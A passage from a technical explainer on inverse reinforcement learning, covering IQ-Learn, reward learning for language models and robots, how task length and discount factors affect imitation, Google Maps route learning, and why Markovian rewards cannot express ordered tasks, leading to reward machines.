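IQ-Learn looks for the Q that maximises the expert's total reward minus V at the start, with a penalty on large rewards. In the undiscounted corridor, V at the start is log Z, so apart from the penalty, the objective is the log-likelihood that maximum entropy IRL maximises. The objective has a single peak as a function of Q, and the learner can maximise it directly.

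With one demonstration, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on five simulated bodies. On the humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. Ho and Ermon had reported expert-level results for GAIL on a humanoid, but the set-ups differ, and adversarial methods are sensitive to small implementation details.

The evidence about the reward is more limited. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics of the environment, so they can't simply be reused in another. Q can depend on actions, as f could in the first version of AIRL, and a high correlation in the original environment is little evidence of how well the reward would work after the dynamics change.

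### Language models

Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation also fits this framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends the token to the text. The transitions are deterministic and known, and only the reward is missing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, which is too many states to enumerate.

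Developers usually teach a model from example answers by supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning already implicitly learns a reward for every token. Cao and colleagues' formula makes this plausible, since any policy π that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward log π. But fine-tuning shares cloning's weakness in unfamiliar states, and according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), cloning's losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

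Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to text. Their training loss for each token is

−log π(a | s) + λ( v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′) )²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The bracket is a reward in the form Cao and colleagues derived, so the second term penalises large implied rewards and ties each token to what follows it. Setting λ to 0 reduces the method to fine-tuning. The method can run on a fixed set of examples, and each update took 4 to 44 per cent longer than fine-tuning, depending on model size.

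On summarisation, translation and school mathematics, it gave small improvements in quality and clearly more varied answers. The gains were larger when the answers were longer or there were fewer examples. GAIL was much harder to use. It had to start from a fine-tuned model, and it was very difficult to stabilise on one family of models.

The true reward behind human text is unknown, so Wulfmeier and colleagues checked how closely the recovered reward's ranking of the model's outputs matched the ranking by standard quality scores. They used a version of the method that also learns from the model's own outputs. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics, where the score depends only on the final number. For plain fine-tuning, it was close to zero. They did not train a new model on the reward.

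More recent work does use the reward. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, went back to hand-chosen features so that people could inspect the result. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers covering helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. A simple discriminator learns which combinations of these numbers distinguish expert answers from the model's, and the reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's output. GPT-5.1 wrote the expert answers, either for adults or for children.

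They first tested a fixed reward by letting it choose the best of 16 answers from a model. Its choice beat another of the 16, picked at random, in 58.2 per cent of comparisons, leaving out ties. The gain is modest, perhaps because the 16 answers were often much alike. They then used PARED to train a small model on 4,000 demonstrations, with another language model as the judge:

| Training | Wins against the original model |
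|---|---|
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

The demonstrations therefore contained information that fine-tuning had not extracted. Simply maximising the two scores made the fine-tuned model worse, so it mattered that PARED learned how the features combine in good answers. But PARED keeps refitting its discriminator as the model changes, so this second experiment tests the whole procedure, and only the first tests a fixed reward.

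Other researchers apply the same ideas to reasoning, where a program can't always check the answer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward for each step of an expert's reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) needs only the expert's final answers, and trains a model against a critic that must distinguish the model's answers from the expert's.

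A language model can also write the reward function as computer code. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), an evolutionary search improves the model's proposed functions until they fit the demonstrations. People can read and check the code. In the paper's experiments, policies trained on these rewards did well compared with both imitation learning and reinforcement learning with the true reward, on tasks that included operating a phone.

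### Back to robots

Learning a reward from video is harder, because video shows what happened but not which motor commands caused it. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) had a real robot learn a reward, a value function and a model of its surroundings together. The robot samples possible actions, predicts their outcomes and uses the current reward and value to choose among them.

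The robot learned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere in under 40 minutes, with a success rate of 82 per cent. With the same amount of practice and the same number of demonstrations, behaviour cloning reached 12 per cent and reinforcement learning 0 per cent, although behaviour cloning was given the expert's actions and reinforcement learning was given a hand-written reward. Learning one task also helped the robot with others. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how good the learned reward would be on its own.

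Language can reduce the ambiguity of robot demonstrations. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes *Masked IRL*, which combines demonstrations with instructions and uses a language model to identify which parts of the state matter for the task. This makes the learner less likely to reward something that happened to be present in every demonstration.

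## Why does a long task make the inference harder?

The walks in the corridor have lasted three moves so far. Longer tasks are harder to learn from, even when the reward depends only on the current state, as in the task of visiting the Office.

Part of the difficulty is computation. Most IRL algorithms have to search for a good policy again each time they revise the reward. A learner that knows how its actions change the state can plan backwards from the end of the task if the number of states is manageable, but one that doesn't has to search by trial and error.

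### One reward in a trillion rooms

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, show how large this search can be. For example, in a building where every corridor ends in a two-way fork and no two routes ever meet again, an agent that makes T turns can arrive in any of 2^T rooms, only one of which contains a reward. Ten turns lead to 1,024 possible rooms, and 40 turns lead to about a trillion.

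Suppose an expert moves through a branching series of rooms and always turns left. Anyone who has seen one demonstration can copy this. But an IRL algorithm that is still adjusting its reward may put the reward in some other room, and the learner then has to find that room without any clues from the empty ones. IRL therefore replaces an easy copying problem with a series of very hard searches. Swamy and colleagues proved that, with |A| actions available at each of T steps, the learner may need on the order of |A|^T steps of practice to come within half of the best possible value.

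This is a worst case, and many real tasks give the learner some sign that it is getting closer. Still, a demonstration shows where a good policy spends its time, and the search does not use that information.

### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues use this information by restarting the learner in states from the demonstrations. Their first algorithm works backwards:

1. Put the learner in a state that the expert reached just before the last move, and learn the last move.
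2. Put it in a state that the expert reached one move earlier, and learn that move, using the policy from step 1 for the rest of the episode.
3. Continue in this way back to the start.

At each stage the learner has only one new decision to make. In the building with the forks, it starts at the last fork on the expert's route and compares two rooms. The practice needed at each stage grows with T³, where T is the length of the task, instead of exponentially. A second algorithm learns a single policy for the whole task by starting at random points along the demonstrations.

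Training the learner in states the expert visited weakens the guarantee. When the learner performs the task, it has to start at the beginning, and an early mistake may take it to states the expert didn't visit. If its average training error is ε per step, its total loss over T steps can reach about εT². Ordinary IRL, which always starts at the beginning, has a total loss of at most εT if it can reduce its own training error to ε.

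Behaviour cloning has the same T² guarantee and needs no practice, but restarting can still do better. Suppose a road has three lanes, the expert keeps to the middle one, and only the bottom lane is bad. The learner's policy for the second move sometimes slips down a lane. A clone copies the expert's first move, which is straight ahead, so a slip then puts it in the bottom lane for the rest of the trip. The backward algorithm chooses its first move after learning the later ones, so it moves up a lane first, and a slip only returns it to the middle lane.

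A third method, FILTER, starts the learner from one of the expert's states with probability α, and from the beginning otherwise. The learner's loss is at most the smaller of the two bounds, each with its own training error. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that mixing the starts keeps either error small, so the evidence for FILTER is experimental.

Each learner received 25 demonstrations of simulated tasks lasting up to 1,000 steps. On the walking tasks, the researchers replaced some of the learner's actions with random ones, because plain cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER found good policies faster than a strengthened version of GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, on four of five tasks. For walking, starting from the expert's states half the time worked better than always starting from them, perhaps because the learner also has to build up speed. In large mazes,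 where the main difficulty is finding the way, starting from the expert's states every time worked best.

A robot can be started in mid-stride or halfway through a maze in a simulator, but usually not in a laboratory. Two later papers use the expert's states without restarting the learner from them. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024), the learner adds the expert's recorded moves to its training data. When it estimates the value of a state the expert visited, it also uses the action the expert took from that state. Both changes made learning considerably faster on standard simulated robots.

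*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why such shortcuts are safe. To match the expert, the learner only has to compete with policies that visit similar states, so it doesn't need the best policy for every reward the algorithm tries. With the expert's moves included in its stored data, a learner reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance on four simulated bodies after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps of practice. That is far less than exponential growth would require, but still a lot of practice for a real robot.

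### How copying errors compound

The T² in these guarantees comes from an older argument about cloning, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces to Ross and Bagnell (2010). Suppose the coffee room door locks behind anyone who enters. The expert makes K trips from the Hall to the Office and back. A clone has learned to turn right, but on each trip it turns left with probability ε, and its first mistake leaves it stuck in Coffee for good.

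The chance that the clone is stuck by trip k is at most kε. The expected number of Office visits it loses is therefore at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + K) = εK(K + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the number of trips. If the door doesn't lock, the clone returns to the Hall after each mistake and loses one visit, so the expected loss is only εK. For a mistake rate of one in 1,000, the expected losses are:

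| Trips | Visits lost if the door stays open | Visits lost if the door locks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

The same reasoning applies to any task with a reward of up to 1 per step. By step t, the chance that the clone has left the expert's path is at most tε, and in the worst case it gets no reward from then on. Summing the expected loss over all T steps gives about εT²/2.

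No correction helps once the learner is behind a locked door, but many mistakes are easier to recover from. Foster and colleagues measure how serious a mistake can be by μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the open corridor, μ is one Office visit. When μ is small, it helps to have the expert correct the learner's own attempts, as in DAgger, the method from the Stanford lecture notes. The corrections teach the learner how to recover from its mistakes, and the upper bound on its loss grows with μT instead of T².

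IRL reduces the bound on the loss from order T² to order T by a different method, in which the learner runs its own policy from the start and compares its total reward with the expert's. If the two totals differ by at most εT under every reward function the learner considers, and the true reward function is one of them, then the learner's real loss is also at most εT, as in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

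The locked door does as much harm as before, but the training error now includes that harm. Over 100 trips, cloning counts one wrong turn in 1,000, while a comparison of whole walks counts 4.9 missing visits. The IRL learner's training error therefore shows a serious problem, but the learner has to practise to fix it, which brings back the search problem.

### When cloning does not depend on length

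Foster and colleagues showed that cloning is often better than the T² argument implies. They consider ρ, the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in a trajectory, instead of counting mistakes per step. If the total reward always lies between 0 and R, the clone's loss is at most Rρ, because a trajectory with no disagreement earns what the expert earns.

If the expert never acts at random, ρ is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because both take the same actions until they first disagree. The demonstrations are therefore enough to limit ρ, although they contain only states the expert visited. Let n be the number of demonstrations and Π the set of policies the learner can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ,

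loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The formula doesn't contain T, the number of steps in the task. If the agent gets a single reward of 1 for finishing, the length of the task doesn't affect the loss. If every step can give a reward of 1, the maximum total reward R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T. The formula only requires training the clone to make the expert's actions as probable as possible, which is how most developers already train clones.

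The table for the locked door looks so much worse because it fixes the mistake rate at one in 1,000, however many trips there are. But each trip is another example of the same choice, so the mistake rate should fall as demonstrations get longer. After n demonstrations of K trips, all of them right turns, a plausible mistake rate is about 1/(nK). The chance of any mistake in K trips is then about 1/n, regardless of K.

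The result has several conditions:

- The set Π must contain the expert's policy. Otherwise the remaining error can again grow with the length of the task, depending on how one measures the mismatch. A person who reacts to things the robot's camera can't see would break this condition.
- The learner must use the same policy, or at least the same parameters, throughout the task. If it learns a separate rule for every step, log |Π| grows with T. With rewards at every step, the loss then grows with T² again.
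- The expert must not act at random. If it does, and every step can pay, the learner may need on the order of T² demonstrations. A number proportional to T is enough if no single action changes the outcome by much.

When the first two conditions hold, no method can improve on this dependence on length for every set of policies, even if it can query the expert. DAgger can still help in some cases, such as when the learner uses a separate rule for each step.

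Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walker and an Atari shooting game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed the same at every length, and gave the clones the same network design as the experts, which guaranteed the first condition. As episodes got longer, the clone's loss hardly changed on the walker and fell slightly in the game. Similarly, Swamy and colleagues observed that 25 demonstrations were enough for a clone to match the expert on tasks of up to 1,000 steps.

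In another test, a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and the loss did rise with length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings require a more complex policy, and they found that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose. The effect was similar but milder in a driving task with obstacles. Extra steps therefore seem to make a task harder for a clone mainly when they make it more complicated, and much less when they repeat the same kind of decision.

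These findings weaken the common argument for IRL that cloning must fail on long tasks. They don't affect the argument that a learned reward transfers better to changed environments, since a cloned policy still turns the wrong way when someone swaps the rooms.

### How far ahead was the expert looking?

A clone can copy an action without knowing whether the expert did it for the sake of the next minute or the next year. An observer who wants the reward needs to know. Suppose a demonstrator passes up one reward now in order to get another one later. The choice implies that the later reward is larger, but how much larger depends on the discount factor:

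| Discount factor | Minimum ratio if the later reward is 5 steps away | Minimum ratio if it is 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | about 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 32 | about 10³⁰ |

The behaviour is the same in every row. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true value is 0.99 overstates the minimum by a factor of 1.6 at five steps and by nearly 14,000 at 100 steps. The discount factor is hard to determine in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary fairly widely.

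They also proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can be serious. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the learner assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the true one, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward. This holds for perfectly optimal experts and for the two usual models of noisy ones, in any environment where actions make a difference.

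Potential-based shaping causes the problem. Suppose the agent in the open corridor gets 1 for each Office visit, has a true discount factor of 0.91 and walks back and forth to the Office indefinitely. A learner that assumes 0.9 can't distinguish this reward from a version shaped with a potential of 1,000 for the Office. The shaping adds 900 to the reward for stepping into the Office and subtracts 1,000 for stepping out. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel. At 0.91, the later penalty is worth 910 at the moment of entry, so each visit loses about 9 even with the original reward of 1. An agent with the shaped reward and the true discount factor would go to Coffee every time. If the potential is large enough, the same failure occurs however small the gap between the two discount factors is.

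Skalse and Abate proved the same result for errors in the transition probabilities. But a wrong guess about how randomly the expert acts does no harm by this measure.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. A learner that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but someone must then ensure that the true reward is still among them. The errors in the table occur without such a contrived reward.

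### When a shorter horizon helps

It might seem that a learner who knows the expert's discount factor should always use it. According to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a smaller one often gives a better policy when demonstrations are scarce. Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor and γ̂ the one the learner uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's loss compared with the expert is at most

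2R_max / (1 − γ̂)² × √( log(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N )

+ R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / ( (1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂) )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, N is the number of state-action pairs in the demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term is the error from estimating the reward with limited data, and it grows as γ̂ increases. The second is the error from using too short a horizon, and it vanishes when γ̂ reaches γ₀. The best γ̂ may therefore lie between 0 and γ₀.

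The paper explains the first term as overfitting. Its argument assumes that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is already fixed. Under that assumption, only one policy can be optimal at γ̂ = 0, whereas almost any policy can be when γ̂ is near 1, so a learner with little data has many more wrong policies it could choose. However, a learner that is free to choose the rewards can make any policy optimal even at γ̂ = 0. The bound is also loose. If γ₀ is 0.99 and γ̂ is 0.9, the second term alone allows a loss of 90 per cent of the largest possible value.

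The experiments are better evidence. The researchers used four kinds of small grid task with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. For both the linear program of 2000 and maximum entropy IRL, the best discount factor was below 0.99 at every amount of data they tried. For the linear program, the best discount factor was high when data were very scarce, because the learner had to extrapolate to states it had not seen. With more data it fell, then rose again once data were plentiful.

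A learner can find a good discount factor without knowing the true one. The researchers fitted rewards to 80 per cent of the data under each of 20 discount factors and kept the factor that best predicted the rest. This did almost as well as choosing the factor using the expert's full policy, and better than using 0.99.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the grid experiments tested only whether the learner acts like the expert in the same environment. A wrong discount factor can improve imitation and still distort what the reward implies about the expert's preferences.

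### Plans whose purpose shows late

Observers rarely see a long plan from beginning to end, which, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, makes it easy to misread. For example, a student who revises every evening in March for a June exam looks like someone who enjoys revising if the observer watches for only a week. A service that records a few minutes from each of a million people has plenty of data, but the data may not show what any of them was working towards.

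A model can predict the next evening's revision well and still be wrong about the reason for it. Checking its predictions against more recordings of the same length would not reveal the mistake. Steinhardt has pointed out that machine learning in general is good at predicting what can be observed but offers much less assurance about the hidden quantities in a model.

In a note on the essay, Rohin Shah observes that short recordings would not be a problem if the observer had the person's entire policy, including what the student would do if the university canceled the exam. But no one has such a record, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about goals and mistakes would apply even to a complete one.

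### Routes in Google Maps

IRL works well on driving routes, even though a drive across a city can involve hundreds of decisions. Barnes and colleagues learned a reward for a worldwide road network with about 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023).

Standard maximum entropy IRL starts its backward pass at the destination and works outwards one road segment per sweep. If the destination can be anywhere, it needs at least as many sweeps as there are segments in the longest of the shortest routes between points on the map. One way Barnes and colleagues shortened this process was to estimate the value of every segment first, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast standard method for finding the best path through a network. The backward pass then starts much closer to the right answer.

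They also limited how far the model considers alternatives. For the first H steps from the driver's actual route, the model allows for drivers who choose partly at random. After that, it assumes they follow the single best path to the destination, which takes much less computation. With H = 0 this is essentially maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, and with no limit it is maximum entropy IRL. In addition, they divided the world into regions with separate rewards, trained in parallel, and merged road segments that offered the driver no choice.

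In a test on a smaller set of cities, they counted how often each method's route for a car matched the driver's exactly:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest estimated route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-designed penalties | 42.7% |
| New method, linear reward | 45.5% |
| Maximum entropy, most flexible reward | 50.1% |
| New method, most flexible reward | 50.3% |

The new method was barely more accurate than maximum entropy IRL with the same reward. Its main advantage is that users can control the amount of computation. Most of the improvement came from the more flexible reward, which combined a neural network with a sparse linear model. Worldwide, the share of exact matches for cars rose from 42.8 per cent with hand-designed penalties to 49.6 per cent.

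Route planning avoids most of the difficulties of long tasks. The learner has a complete map on which every turn has a predictable result, so it never has to search by trial and error. The model doesn't discount, so there is no discount factor to get wrong. It assumes that drivers count a minute at the end of the trip as much as a minute at the start, which is a fairly natural assumption for a single trip.

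The known destination helps most, because it sets the goal of the trip and leaves only the driver's preferences along the way to infer, such as how much extra time a smoother road is worth. It also lets the same reward work for every trip. Changing the destination changes only where the trip ends, so Google can compute and store the reward for each road segment once, then run a fast path search for each request. A policy would need separate choices for every destination, and stored as a table it would have about 200 million times as many entries as the reward.

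## Why can a reward on single states not describe an ordered task?

The goal of a drive to a known destination is to reach a place. Other tasks require the agent to do things in a particular order, and a reward on single states can fail to describe these tasks even when they are short. In the corridor's ordered task, the agent fetches a coffee and then delivers it to the Office, which takes only three moves.

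Let c be the reward for Coffee and o the reward for the Office. The Hall's reward again makes no difference, so we can leave it out. HCHO then earns γc + γ³o. To be the only best walk, it has to beat these two:

- HCHC, which earns γc + γ³c. HCHO beats it only if o > c.
- HOHO, which earns γo + γ³o. HCHO beats it only if c > o.

No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, whatever the discount factor. If c = o, all four walks tie, so HCHO can be one of the best walks but not the only one. The agent has to turn left on its first visit to the Hall and right on its second, but a reward on cells ranks the two turns the same way on both visits.

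Attaching the reward to moves instead of cells helps only because the episode stops before the agent leaves the last room. Without discounting, a reward of 2 for leaving Coffee and 1 for entering the Office gives HCHO a total of 3, and no other walk gets more than 2. If the agent must return to the Hall at the end, every trip into a room earns the full reward for entering and leaving, and the same two conditions rule out HCHOH.

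### Perfect demonstrations, one success in four

Suppose maximum entropy IRL receives a thousand demonstrations of HCHO. Without discounting, each counts as one visit to Coffee and one to the Office. If c = o, all four walks are equally likely under the model, so the expected number of visits to each room is also one. Since the counts match, the gradient is zero and the algorithm stops. An agent that follows the resulting policy turns left or right at random and completes the task in one episode out of four on average.

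Better optimisation can't improve on this, because the algorithm has already found the best reward available to it. Any reward on cells gives the agent the same probability p of turning left on both visits to the Hall, so the probability of HCHO is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. More demonstrations don't change the visit counts, and a neural network that outputs one reward per cell still gives only one number to Coffee and one to the Office.

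Checking the visit counts would not reveal the problem either, since they match exactly. The likelihood is a better check, because the fitted model assigns each demonstration a probability of 1/4, the same as a model that has learned nothing.

Longer tasks make the failure worse. If the agent has to make K deliveries in the shortest time, it faces 2K choices in the Hall and gets them all right with probability 1/4^K, which is about one in a million for ten deliveries.

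### What Markovian rewards can express

A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, or on the current transition. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. The corridor task that ends back in the Hall is an example of the third kind, with HCHOH ranked above the other three walks.

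One example is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. A reward that makes both "always up" and "always right" optimal also makes a zigzag optimal, because the agent can switch between two equally good actions without losing any reward.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the general rule that a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markovian reward if and only if one can describe it by listing the permitted actions separately for each state. Suppose the walk in the corridor never ends and the agent should alternate between Coffee and the Office. If the list for the Hall contains only "left", the agent never delivers anything. If it contains both directions, going to Coffee every time is also optimal.

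Skalse and Abate's main theorems concern other kinds of task, but memory is often the difficulty there too. For example, an agent might collect two kinds of reward and have to maximize the smaller total. Its best next action then depends on how much of each it already has. Skalse and Abate point out that most algorithms for learning rewards fit a Markovian reward, so in many situations they use a wrong model.

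Abel and colleagues give an algorithm, based on linear programming, that quickly finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks are weak evidence about the tasks people set, but they show that the failures go beyond a few contrived examples.

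Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable Markovian reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This is a problem for IRL because the main reason to learn a reward is to reuse it in other environments.

Using several rewards at once makes more tasks expressible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proved that several Markovian rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. But these policies choose an action from the current state alone, so they cannot turn left on one visit to the Hall and right on the next. In the corridor, one could count visits to Coffee and to the Office separately and require at least one of each, but HOHC would pass as well as HCHO because the counts ignore order.

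All these limits apply to rewards defined on the environment's original states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple procedure for constructing new states can resolve one of the counterexamples. The same approach works for ordered tasks if the new states include the relevant part of the agent's history.

### Ways to add memory

The simplest addition to the state is a clock. If the state is a cell plus the number of moves so far, the learner can give a reward of 1 for being in Coffee after one move and another 1 for being in the Office after three. HCHO is then the single best walk. But a clock records only how much time has passed, not whether the agent has a coffee. On a slippery floor, the agent might need two attempts to reach Coffee, and the rewards would then come at the wrong times. A clock also multiplies the number of states by the length of the task, so a thousand-move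 task needs a thousand copies of every cell.

Another option is to add a bit to the state for each place and switch it on when the agent first visits that place. A single delivery needs only a bit for Coffee, because the reward at the Office can then be given only when that bit is on. With k places, each cell can have up to 2^k combinations of bits.

Bits fail when the agent has to repeat a subgoal, a condition that it must meet on the way to completing the task. Suppose the agent should make two deliveries, HCHOHCHO. After the first, the bits for both rooms are on and stay on, so the second delivery again has only one reward for Coffee and one for the Office, which leads to the same contradiction. A list of remaining subtasks has a similar weakness. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, give the example of a task that consists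 of a, then b, then a again. They distinguish the two visits to a by also recording how far the task has progressed.

A neural network can learn what to record. A recurrent network processes the trajectory one step at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises it, while an attention network can use earlier steps directly. Either can in principle represent order and repetition, within the limits of its size. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) lists recurrent networks among the usual ways to give an agent memory, along with networks that have a separate memory store and memories that the agent controls through its actions.

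This flexibility makes the inference harder. A reward on histories could give a different value to each of the million or so corridor walks of 40 moves. It could fit the demonstrations by rewarding only the demonstrated sequences of cells, but that reward would be useless in a building with a longer corridor. Abel and colleagues doubt that general rewards on histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length.

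A finite automaton stores much less. It has a fixed number of nodes, is in one of them at any time, and moves between them depending on what happens. Unlike a bit that stays on permanently, it can return to an earlier node, so it can handle any number of deliveries.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an automaton for this purpose. The automaton uses a short list of events, such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office". A labelling function L takes a state and returns the events that hold there. In the corridor, L(C) = {coffee}, L(O) = {office} and L(H) is empty.

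A reward machine then has four parts:

- a finite set of nodes U
- a start node u₀
- a transition function δ_u(u, L(s′)), which gives the next node from the current node and the events in the new state
- a reward function δ_r(u, u′), which gives the reward for going from node u to node u′, or for staying if they are the same.

In the general definition, δ_r returns a whole Markovian reward function for each pair of nodes, so the reward can also depend on the state and action. A single number per pair is enough for the corridor.

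Two nodes solve the ordered task:

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee (start) | anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | office | No coffee | 1 |
| Has coffee | anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

HCHO earns one reward, when the agent reaches the Office with a coffee. The other three walks earn nothing. A delivery returns the machine to its start node, so HCHOHCHO earns two rewards, more than any other walk of that length.

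### Making the reward Markovian again

The reward for entering the Office now depends on the past, but only through the current node. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore combine the environment and the machine in a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a node. Its transition probabilities are

P( (s′, u′) | (s, u), a ) = T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

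and its reward for this transition is δ_r(u, u′). The agent moves through the environment exactly as before, and the node follows automatically. In the product MDP, the reward is Markovian, and every ordinary method for solving MDPs applies.

The Hall is now two states, one without coffee and one with it, and the agent can turn left in the first and right in the second. With γ = 0.9 and one move remaining, the Hall is worth 0.9 with coffee and 0 without it. Working backwards from these values, we get 0.729 for turning left at the start and 0 for turning right.

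Maximum entropy IRL now works too, if someone supplies the machine's nodes and transitions so that the learner only has to infer r, the reward for a delivery. HCHO has weight e^r and the other three walks each have weight 1, so the probability of HCHO is e^r / (e^r + 3). At r = 0, this is 1/4, as before. But the demonstrations contain one delivery per walk and the model's expected number is only 0.25, so the gradient is 0.75 instead of zero, and the learner raises r. At r = 5, the agent completes the task 98 per cent of the time.

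Adding the machine's nodes enlarges the set of states. With |S| environment states and |U| nodes, the product has |S| × |U| states, or six in the corridor. The agent can reach only four of these, because entering Coffee always gives it a coffee and entering the Office always takes it away. On a map with 300,000 road segments, a machine with five nodes would produce 1.5 million states. If the steps of a task have a fixed order, the number of nodes grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a task usually has far fewer steps than moves.

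Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the practice this requires. The node doesn't affect how the agent moves, so the agent can learn from one real move what would have happened in every node. If it enters the Office without a coffee, it can use that experience to learn how to get there when it has one. Demonstrations can't be reused in the same way, because what the expert does with a coffee in hand is weak evidence of what it wants without one.

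Training a separate policy for each node change to finish as fast as possible can make the whole task take longer. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an office with two coffee machines. An agent trained only to get coffee quickly goes to the nearer one, even if the other would make the whole trip shorter. Planning in the product MDP avoids this, because the value of getting a coffee includes the rest of the journey.

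### What a reward machine leaves out

A reward machine with one node can express any Markovian reward. With more nodes, it can reward any pattern of events that a regular expression can describe, including sequences, loops and conditions. It can count to any fixed number by using a node for each count, but it can't count without limit. For example, if there is no maximum number of orders, no reward machine can check that an agent has delivered exactly as many coffees as people have ordered. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, extends reward machines beyond finite automata.

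Some goals concern an endless walk as a whole. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines can't express these goals, but temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "never enter Coffee", can. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal and traced this difference to continuity. If an agent that always obeyed the rule in an endless corridor gains even a tiny chance of turning left on each visit to the Hall, it will eventually enter Coffee, so its probability of obeying the rule falls from 1 to 0. But its discounted reward from any reward machine changes only slightly, because most of the mistakes come far in the future.

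The simple task requires ranking HOHO above HOHC and HOHC above HCHC. A single rule can't do this because it is either true or false of a walk, but a reward machine can. Subramani and colleagues found that no method they compared was both the most expressive and easy to optimise. They considered only policies that depend on the current state, and not all of their results carry over to agents with memory.

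The labelling function is a more practical limit, because someone has to choose the events and provide a reliable way to detect them. If the list for the corridor left out the coffee machine, the events would be the same whether the agent went there or stayed in the Hall, and adding nodes would not distinguish the two cases.

### Subtasks in any order

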